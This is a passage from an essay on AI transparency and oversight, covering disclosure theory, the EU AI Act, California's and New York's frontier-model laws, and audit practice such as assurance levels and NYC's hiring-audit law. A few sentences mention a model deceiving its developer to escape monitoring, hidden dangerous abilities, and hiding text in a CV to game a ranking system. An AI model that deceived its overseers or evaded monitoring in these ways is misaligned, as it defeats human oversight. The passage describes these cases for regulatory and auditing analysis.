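A buyer needs at least a rough idea of f, and an announcement that a system has passed does not include it. If she mistakes the lenient check for the strict one, she will be 88% confident when only 67% is justified.

A provider that designs its own test can take advantage of this without lying or hiding anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant but must report everything he finds. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would win the prosecutor 30% of his cases. He does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones:

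0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7 = 0.60

Now 60% of defendants look guilty, and half of those are. The judge convicts everyone who looks guilty, without making a mistake in her reasoning. An AI company could likewise choose a benchmark that every good system and just enough bad ones would pass. Requiring the company to publish the full results would not help, so someone else has to choose the benchmark.

### Track records instead of mechanisms

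Advocates of transparency often want evidence about how a model works inside. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people are justified in believing a system's outputs if the process behind them reliably gives good results, even if nobody can follow the calculations. Their view is called *computational reliabilism*.

Durán and Pozzi describe three kinds of evidence for this reliability. The first is technical performance, including how carefully the developers tested the system and collected its data. The second is the use of established scientific knowledge and methods. The third is scrutiny by other researchers and the wider community. For example, a system made by BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it could increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the company's team agreed to be cautious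 about recommending it for those patients. The debate gave doctors better grounds for judging the suggestion without anyone having to examine how the model worked internally.

Durán and Pozzi also see a regress in attempts to explain models. Researchers often explain a model with a second, simpler one, which may itself be biased or leave out something important. Checking the second model might require a third. At some point people have to accept a tool because it has worked well, which is what reliabilists recommend in the first place.

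This objection narrows the third premise but does not refute it. Somebody still has to disclose the track record, in enough detail for others to see which cases it covers. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that reliabilism also has gaps. A diagnostic system can be reliable overall and still misdiagnose a cancer patient as healthy, and it is unclear whether her doctors may keep relying on it afterwards. Assessors may also have only a few indicators of reliability, and so give them too much weight.

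A track record also does not show whether a particular decision was made on legitimate grounds. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a model that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, so one might suspect that the model had used his origins against him. An analysis of each input's influence attributed the result mostly to his marital status, relationship and education. The model's overall accuracy could not have shown whether his origins played a part. A customer who suspects discrimination therefore needs to know the reasons for the decision, even if the track record is enough for a bank that wants to know whether its model works.

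### When disclosure changes the work

The third premise also tacitly assumes that publishing evidence about people's work doesn't change the work. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen disputes this in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Experts often act for reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they have to justify themselves to outsiders, they may invent reasons to give the public. Nguyen is more worried that they will do only what they can justify in terms outsiders accept.

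Suppose a safety tester suspects that a chatbot gives teenagers bad advice late in long conversations. Her company publishes one safety figure, the share of harmful answers to a fixed list of 1,000 questions. She can justify time spent lowering that figure more easily than time spent investigating her suspicion, so the figure falls and nobody looks into the long conversations.

O'Neill found similar effects in British public services. Schools had reason to choose exam boards with easier exams, even if the syllabus was worse, and hospitals to favour whichever procedures shortened their waiting lists fastest. Erlei and colleagues mention research finding that public report cards in health care changed how providers behaved but also encouraged them to be selective about their patients.

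Defenders of transparency can reply that disclosure is often meant to change people's behaviour. Erlei and colleagues also cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and sent more customers to the cleaner ones. Experts can also be wrong or self-serving, and engineers who consider bias testing a distraction should have to explain themselves to the people their system affects. Nguyen accepts that transparency protects the public against corruption and bias, and presents the problem as a trade-off.

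His objection is strongest where the published measure is a poor substitute for the real aim. Hygiene grades work well because what inspectors look for is close to what diners care about. A fixed list of questions is a much poorer measure of the safety of a chatbot that people use for all kinds of tasks. Experts can avoid some of the damage by answering to other experts, and O'Neill similarly recommends that professionals account for their work to people with enough time and experience to assess it.

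### Whether the audience can use the evidence

Her main criticism of transparency concerns the fourth premise. She argues that public bodies already publish enormous amounts of information, and trust does not seem to have grown as a result. Unsorted information confuses people who have no means of checking it. They tend to become cynical about everyone, which harms honest professionals as well as dishonest ones. Openness can therefore increase suspicion without helping people judge who deserves trust.

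AI companies' safety reports could easily lead readers to distrust the more careful companies. A company that tests its model thoroughly will find more faults than one that hardly tests at all, and readers may only count the faults that each company publishes.

O'Neill also thinks that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. People trust their doctors and relatives without knowing everything about them. Publicity can make people less honest, as when employers write bland references because they expect others to read them. A company that expects journalists to read its incident reports may word them vaguely.

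Her historical evidence is weak. She says that trust seems to have receded as transparency has advanced, but in the same lectures she doubts that people really trust less than they used to, since they still drink tap water and want operations. Any extra suspicion might also be warranted if openness exposed real failures. But her argument about checking does not depend on this history. She holds that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to a particular source and test it. Publishing a document does not give much of the public that ability, so the fourth premise is false for them, though it can still be true for specialists.

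In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise the related objection that seeing a system is not the same as understanding or controlling it. An AI application includes code, data, people and institutions, all of which change over time, so inspecting the code on one day may reveal little about how the whole system behaves. Durán and Pozzi make a similar point about medicine. Knowing that a system classified a mole as melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and more than 6 mm wide does not establish that the classification was correct.

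Understanding a decision does not give a person control over it either. If the accountant from the earlier example learns that the software rejected her because it did not recognise her foreign qualification, the rejection still stands unless she has a right of appeal. Ananny and Crawford warn that when transparency reveals harm that people can do nothing about, it may only make them more cynical.

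A defender of transparency can reply that people need information to exercise control, even if information alone is not enough. The accountant could not write a good appeal without knowing why she was rejected. Some audiences also have power she lacks. A regulator can fine the company, and the retail chain can cancel its contract. Whether disclosure leads to action therefore depends on who receives it and what the law or a contract allows them to do.

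### The argument with intermediaries

These objections do most damage to the idea that ordinary people will read disclosures and work out for themselves which systems to trust. The argument is more plausible if specialists do this for them:

1. Most people cannot judge an AI application themselves, even with full documentation.
2. Their trust is warranted only if it responds to evidence, either directly or through someone else's judgement.
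3. Intermediaries such as auditors, regulators and researchers can obtain evidence that separates good systems from bad.
4. They can assess this evidence and report a conclusion that the public can understand.
5. The public has good reason to trust these intermediaries.
6. Therefore, people can have warranted trust in an application they cannot check.

This arrangement has a long history. According to Dranove and Jin, the Chicago Board of Trade set up a grading system for wheat in 1848. In 1894, American fire insurers founded a bureau, later named Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported on their safety. Shoppers did not need to understand wiring to rely on its reports.

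The revised argument assumes that intermediaries have the skill to test AI and access to the system people actually use. It also assumes that their verdict still applies after the next update, and that someone will act on a bad verdict. The fifth premise is the most demanding new assumption. Certifiers often earn their fees from the companies they assess, and Dranove and Jin note that many people blamed bond-rating agencies for the financial crisis because the agencies had rated firms as sound. *Intermediaries Revisited* criticises legal scholars for assuming that concern for their reputation keeps certifiers almost infallible. Critics have repeatedly accused even the most established certifiers of laxity, self-dealing and collusion.

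Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose again that 60% of systems are trustworthy. A strict certifier passes 95% of the trustworthy systems and 20% of the others, while a lax one passes every system. If all providers used the strict certifier, a certificate would justify 88% confidence that a system is trustworthy. If a quarter of the providers of each kind of system used the lax certifier instead, and buyers could not tell the certificates apart, that confidence would fall to 78%.

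But providers can usually choose their certifier, and untrustworthy providers have the most to gain from a lax one. If they all chose the lax certifier and all the trustworthy providers chose the strict one, a certificate would justify only 59% confidence, slightly less than the buyer's initial 60%. The lemons problem would then apply to certificates instead of AI systems.

O'Neill accepts that there is no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians. The fifth premise can still be reasonable, because a certifier is often easier to judge than an AI system. Journalists and consumer groups can find out who pays the certifier, how many clients it turns down and how often products it approved later caused harm, if it has to publish these facts.

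## What regulators are told

A regulator has a narrower task than an assessor, who judges how trustworthy a system is. The regulator has to decide whether a company broke a particular rule and may have to defend that decision in court.

Suppose the accountant complains to a regulator that the job-ranking software failed to recognise her foreign qualification. The regulator needs to know which version of the software scored her, how that version did in tests, and what the developer knew about its handling of foreign qualifications when selling it. If the developer never tested for this, its documents won't be enough to decide the complaint, and the regulator needs the power to obtain the software and test it. Without that information, the regulator may have to drop the case, whereas a customer could simply buy from another developer.

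### The European file

The EU AI Act gives regulators several kinds of information. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) amended the Act and changed some of its most important dates.

Regulators get the most detail from the technical documentation, which the provider of a high-risk system must write before selling the system and keep up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, part of an online guide to the Act, the file must clearly give authorities the information they need to judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

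The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the file. For the job-ranking software, the file would state its purpose and version, where the past applications came from and who labelled them, and what the software optimises for. It would also explain the decision to remove career breaks, even though this reduced accuracy somewhat. It would include signed and dated test reports, accuracy for particular groups of applicants, the ways recruiters can oversee the ranking, the known risks, and a plan for monitoring the software after sale. Annex IV requires *all* test reports and a description of relevant changes, so the first version's nine-point gap between men and women arguably belongs in the file too.

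The provider keeps this file and hands it over when an authority asks. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside body in checking compliance before sale. A provider of hiring software checks its own compliance, so people outside the company might never read the file.

| What the provider supplies | Who can see it | Applies from |
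|---|---|---|
| Technical file for a high-risk system | Authorities, on request | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Registration of a system in a listed area | Mostly public | Formally 2 August 2026 |
| Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Formally 2 August 2026 |
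| Technical file for a general-purpose model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Reports of serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, with the same extension for older models |

The omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The duties to register and to report incidents are in other parts, so formally they were not postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2026 as the date for incident reports. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see whom the two duties could bind.

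The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before their compliance date, unless the provider later changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. If the developer starts selling its ranking software in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes afterwards, it may never have to write the file.

### Registration and incident reports

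Authorities learn that a system exists when its provider registers itself and the system in an EU database, most of which the public can search. Providers also have to register any system in a listed area that they have judged not to be high-risk, for example because it only does a minor preparatory task.

The omnibus deleted two items from this second kind of entry, including a short summary of the company's reasons for deciding that the system was not high-risk. The company still has to write its assessment, and national authorities can request it, but a journalist searching the database will no longer find the reasons there. The change saves companies a little and removes the part of the entry that outsiders could most easily have challenged.

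Incident reports cover what happens after a system goes on sale. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten if someone may have died because of the system. *Article 73*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

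The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives building public trust as one aim of incident reports, along with detecting risks early and ensuring accountability. The reports will probably work better for harms that are easily noticed, such as a medical device injuring a patient, than for those that appear only in statistics. If ranking software puts qualified women slightly too low, no single rejection looks like an incident, so the provider has to look for the breach of equality law across many decisions before it can report it.

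For general-purpose models, the file describes the model itself in detail that chatbot users and companies building on the model would not normally see. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, a law firm's copy of the list, begins with the tasks the model is meant to perform. The level of detail required depends on the model's size and risk. The list also includes the computing power used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption. AI21 Labs stopped publishing such figures between 2024 and 2025, but the AI Office can still ask for them.

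Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said clearly that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because a company that expects its report to be used against it has a reason to decide that nothing serious happened.

### The power to demand more

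The Act lets national authorities see a high-risk system's documentation and the data that the provider used to train and test it. They can also see the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough.

The omnibus spells out similar powers for the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. With some exceptions, the Office supervises applications whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office would supervise the retail chain's ranking software if the supplier had built it on its own language model, but a national authority would do so if the supplier had used another company's model.

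The Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It must answer a formal decision. To look beyond the file that the company wrote, officials can also enter business premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order the company to keep documents or give access to its system. A company that refuses can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses.

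### California and New York

Two American states, California and New York, have laws on *frontier* models, the largest general-purpose AI models. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

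| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same |
| Only the state sees: incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of establishing, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Only the state sees: risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Summary every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to |
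| State reports to the governor and legislature | Anonymised yearly summary of incidents, from 2027 | The same, from 2028, with any recommended changes to the law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two states as identical. The main practical difference is how soon developers must report an incident after discovering it, which is within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Under both laws, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

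The two laws define an incident narrowly. The definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It also covers loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a leading model's weights were stolen, neither law would require a report of the theft as such until someone had been hurt, and by then the most useful time for a warning would have passed.

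Both laws define a *catastrophic risk* as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A hiring system could wrongly reject 100,000 people and still fall far short of this threshold. Regulators therefore learn about quite different things through the European and American channels, and a company could comply fully with SB 53 while its customers' applications discriminated.

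California's legislators cited public trust as one reason for SB 53, writing that greater transparency "can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust". The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Grossman's and Milgrom's models assume a similar ban on lying. But SB 53 itself gives the office that receives the reports no power to inspect a developer or demand further documents. The state's Attorney General can sue and seek evidence through the lawsuit, but that is slower than sending inspectors.

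### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that a complete file would show competitors how a product works and attackers where it is weak. This is a good reason not to publish the whole file, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator, because officials who handle information under the AI Act must protect trade secrets and source code. California and New York exempt incident reports and the summaries about internal use from their freedom of information laws. Both states let developers black out parts of the documents they publish. Developers must keep the original for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what they removed and why. Neither state has to approve the redactions first, so a developer could remove something embarrassing and call it a trade secret until someone asked to see the original.

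Confidential files also create a security problem, because an office that holds reports from every leading developer is an attractive target. SB 53 restricts reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More states would then learn of a danger quickly, but more people would have access to the reports.

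Confidentiality also hurts buyers. The yearly incident summaries will not name companies. If one developer had six incidents and its competitors had none, customers would learn only that there were six, and might think a little less of every developer, including the careful ones. Buyers would again face Akerlof's lemons problem. The state would have to act on the incidents, because customers would not know which developer had them.

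### Who reads the files

Regulators also need people who can understand what companies send them. The omnibus cites EU countries' delays in setting up their national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also instructs the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests that legislators did not take this for granted. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September 2026, a little over three months before New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

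The earlier example of a strict check can show how much staffing matters. Suppose again that 60% of systems are trustworthy, and that a careful review would clear 95% of those and 20% of the others. If the regulator reviews every system and removes those it does not clear, 88% of the systems left on the market are trustworthy. If it has time to review only half of them, chosen at random, the figure is 71%. If it reviews a random one in ten, the figure is 62%, only slightly above the 60% expected without a regulator.

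A sensible regulator would use complaints and incident reports to help find the worst systems, rather than pick at random. The chance of an inspection also gives companies a reason to be careful, much as the chance of a tax inspection keeps many people honest. Both effects could make a small office more useful than these figures suggest. However, complaints are a poor guide to hidden faults, because most rejected applicants do not know how the software treated other people.

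Regulators can raise money more easily than they can hire experts. New York will charge large frontier developers a proportionate share of the cost of running its office, so the office's budget need not depend on taxpayers. The AI Office may appoint outside experts and can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. But the people best able to judge frontier models often work for the companies that build them, or could earn much more there.

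### Process without outcomes

Another criticism is that regulators will receive many documents about procedures and little information about how systems treat people. The working paper *An analysis of the technical documentation requirements of the AI Act* (2025) found several inconsistencies and ambiguities in the wording of Article 11 and Annex IV. Some are harmless; for example, two consecutive items in Annex IV require a basic description of the user interface.

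The criticism applies only partly to Annex IV, which requires test results and accuracy figures for specific groups. This makes it better than the VDE specification's indicators for fairness during development, which cover only procedures. But the provider chooses the performance measures, explains why they are appropriate, and runs the tests before sale on data it has selected. A regulator would learn more from a year of real use, by seeing how many qualified women applied to the retail chain and how many reached a recruiter.

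The plan for monitoring a system after sale is supposed to produce such figures. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for these plans, but under the omnibus it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. Two developers of hiring software will then probably monitor different things, so an inspector comparing their files will not be able to tell which product treats applicants better.

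The state laws rely even more on documents that companies design for themselves. A large frontier developer writes its own safety framework and chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It can be fined for breaking the framework, which gives the document some force, but less if the framework contains few commitments.

### Whether regulators act on what they learn

The best evidence that reporting duties can have consequences comes from self-driving cars. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path, and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its early reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal agency $1.5 million over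 its incomplete reports. Regulators had an obvious injury and a video to compare with Cruise's account, but regulators of hiring software or language models will rarely have either.

There is much less evidence about the newer laws. The EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply, and California's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. New York is still preparing. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, after the state's new office had opened registration for developers. These steps show intent, but it will take some years to find out whether the reports change what companies do.

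### Trusting a regulator nobody can see

The US government has shown it can act on frontier models, but it has revealed little about how it judges them. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November,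 the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

A member of the public might assume a model is fairly safe because the government saw it first and allowed its release. Under Jacovi and Miller's standard, her trust is warranted only if it would change with the quality of the checking. But if officials stopped testing for biological weapons, or began to approve models from companies they favoured, she would see the same releases and trust them just as much. The withdrawals in June are evidence that the government will sometimes intervene, but without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it intervened against the right models.

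People can board aircraft without reading the certification file, which most could not understand, because crashes are public and investigators publish their findings, so a lax aviation regulator would eventually be found out. Early access to AI models has no equivalent yet, so the comparison with aviation does not justify secrecy about it. There is a real security argument for hiding the tests, since a developer could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn what to try. That argument does not justify hiding how many models officials examined, what kinds of danger they looked for, how often they asked for changes, or who made the final decision.

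Confidential disclosure to regulators can still make the public safer, because officials may find a fault and have the developer fix it privately. Whether it gives the public good reason for trust depends on what the regulator reveals about its own work. The AI Office will hold a lot of confidential material, but it must publish its decisions on non-compliance and on commitments it makes binding, including the companies' names and any penalties. This requirement appears to cover decisions that close a case without finding a breach. If so, journalists will be able to check whether systems the Office cleared later caused harm.

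## What auditors are shown

Auditors often see material that companies keep from the public, but unlike regulators, most of them cannot demand it. They usually work under a contract that gives them access to certain systems and records. The public gets a short conclusion and has to decide how far to rely on it without seeing most of the evidence.

### From private evidence to a public opinion

Suppose the developer of the job-ranking software hires an outside firm to audit it. The auditor and the developer first agree on the *scope*, meaning which version she will examine, for which jobs, and whether the audit covers only the model or also how recruiters use the ranking.

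Next come the *criteria*, which she should fix before she sees any results. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) derives criteria for a New York City law on hiring software from the requirements of the law itself. The choice of criteria can decide the outcome. The city's rules use an *impact ratio*, which is the share of one group that the software selects, divided by the share of the group it selects most often. Suppose the 2,000 test applications came from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the first version of the software put 268 men and 232 women in the top quarter. The impact ratio for women is

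(232 / 1,000) / (268 / 1,000) = 0.87

US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, so this version would look acceptable. But it failed the earlier assessment because the gap between qualified men and women was nine percentage points, and the limit was five.

The auditor then needs access to the software, the past applications and the staff. She may repeat some of the developer's own tests, run new ones, and compare what employees tell her with the records. An ordinary audit of a company's IT is more passive. The auditor works through a list of predetermined questions, and the client supplies evidence for its answers (Sewandono, 2023, *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, recommends that auditors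 also borrow from penetration testing. Penetration testers try to break into a computer system by any route they can find. An auditor of the ranking software could similarly hide text in a CV and see whether the score rises.

The auditor drafts her findings, and the developer can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. She then issues an opinion stating her conclusions, how confident she is in them, and what she could not examine. The board receives the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

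If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the developer. Similarly, financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one when they cannot get enough evidence.

### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

In an *internal* audit, a company's own staff check its work. They know the system and can examine it early, when faults are easier to fix, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Brundage and colleagues think internal audits alone can't give outsiders credible assurance, because the auditors aren't independent enough.

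In a *commissioned* audit, the company hires an outside firm under a contract that sets what the auditor may see and publish. The company may influence both. Sewandono interviewed AI auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm, who said that clients mainly wanted assurance to manage their reputation and their relations with outside parties. A company with this motive has little reason to ask for a scope that could lead to embarrassing findings, though it may still get a good audit.

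*Independent* auditors, in the strict sense, choose their own subject and do not need the company's approval. They include academics, journalists and public watchdogs. A university team could send the retail chain hundreds of invented applications and compare the replies. The team could publish whatever it found, but because it would see only the replies, it could not tell whether the software or a recruiter had rejected an applicant. Researchers who test AI products this way may also break the provider's terms of service and lose their accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose *safe harbours*, legal or contractual protections for people who test in good faith and disclose faults responsibly.

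### Auditing a management system or a product

Many companies advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. The certificate covers this management system, not any particular product. The certifier checks, for example, whether the organisation assesses its systems' effects on people and corrects the problems it finds.

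The developer of the ranking software could therefore hold the certificate while selling the version with the nine-point gap. With a sound management system, the developer should eventually find the gap, but only an audit of the product would measure it.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025. It applies to the bodies that audit and certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, and covers matters such as auditor competence. This should make lax certifiers less common, though companies still choose and pay their own certifiers.

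Brundage and colleagues think auditors of frontier developers should judge the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A developer may control its public chatbot well while its engineers use a more powerful internal model with fewer safeguards. Or it may protect customer accounts but leave the model's weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

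### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. The examples here apply them to the ranking software.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could find out | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She submits inputs and sees outputs | Whether a different name on the same CV changes the score | Faults that her test CVs do not trigger |
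| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations, and the ability to modify it | Which information inside the model drives the score | What the developer knew and when |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Whether the developer found a bias and sold the software anyway | Differences between the documents and the running software |

Black-box testing is good at showing that a fault exists but weak at showing that none does. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot *n* requests, chosen at random from real use, and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of this clean result is

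(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, an auditor who tests 300 requests has about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers. An auditor who sees none can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But a chatbot that answers a million requests a day could still give thousands of harmful answers daily.

An auditor who only sends random requests also underestimates what an attacker can do, because attackers search for weak points. White-box access lets her search more efficiently by using the model's internal calculations to design attacks. She can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further, to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. Outside-the-box access helps her decide where to look. If an internal report mentions trouble with foreign qualifications, she can test how the model handles them.

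Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had and what methods they used, because different access supports very different conclusions. For example, "an independent auditor found no bias" could describe an afternoon spent submitting test CVs or six months of work inside the company.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues turn this point into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

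| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the internals, extensive documents and interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Undisclosed training of other models |
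| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company has no hidden training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced visits and checks on the hardware | The company is obeying agreed limits, even if it has been trying to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 looks very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that. A leading developer can easily afford this, but a small company building hiring software could not.

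The scale is useful because it makes auditors state what they have taken on trust. At AAL-1, for example, they largely take the company's word for what it tells them. Stating this could reduce what accountants call the *expectations gap*, in which the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud while the auditor promised much less.

But people could easily misread the levels. A higher level means a more thorough audit, and auditors can conclude from a thorough audit that a company's safeguards are terrible. A customer who sees "AAL-2" on one product and "AAL-1" on another may assume that the first is safer. In her 2009 lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, O'Neill discussed a similar problem with school league tables, which anyone can read but which treat grades in different subjects as equivalent. She also thought that audits should not serve only experts and leave the public with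 publicity material. A level therefore needs a sentence beside it stating the auditor's conclusion.

Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. That is a reason to want separate evidence that audits change how companies behave, though it does not make their account of the different levels wrong. There is some evidence from New York City, but it is not encouraging.

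### Hiring audits in New York City

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though ordinary laws against discrimination still apply.

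The law also leaves auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. The rules require historical data but sometimes allow it to come from other employers. If a retail chain used a bank's data, its applicants could learn very little from the audit, even if it was accurate.

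Enforcement began in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and the required notices from 13. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations involved, says in its summary, *New Research*, that of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

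The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do that. Wright and colleagues therefore use the term "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is hiding an audit or never needed one. In Grossman's model of the apple seller, buyers can treat silence as a bad sign because they know there is a box to label, whereas New York's applicants do not know whether there is any software to audit.

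Some employers did publish bias audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, all the public ones they knew of.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's summary, reports that the department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Publishing the audits therefore achieved little even where employers complied, because the officials responsible for checking them missed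 most of the potential problems that the Comptroller's staff found.

The department had also received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, operators directed only three correctly. But a better telephone service would solve only part of the problem. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know about, so a system that relies on complaints will mostly catch employers that have been fairly open.

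The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt expect these to lead to stronger and more structured enforcement (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city could also ask employers whether they use automated tools and require those that say no to confirm it in writing, since a false statement would be easier to punish than silence.

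### METR's assessment of Anthropic

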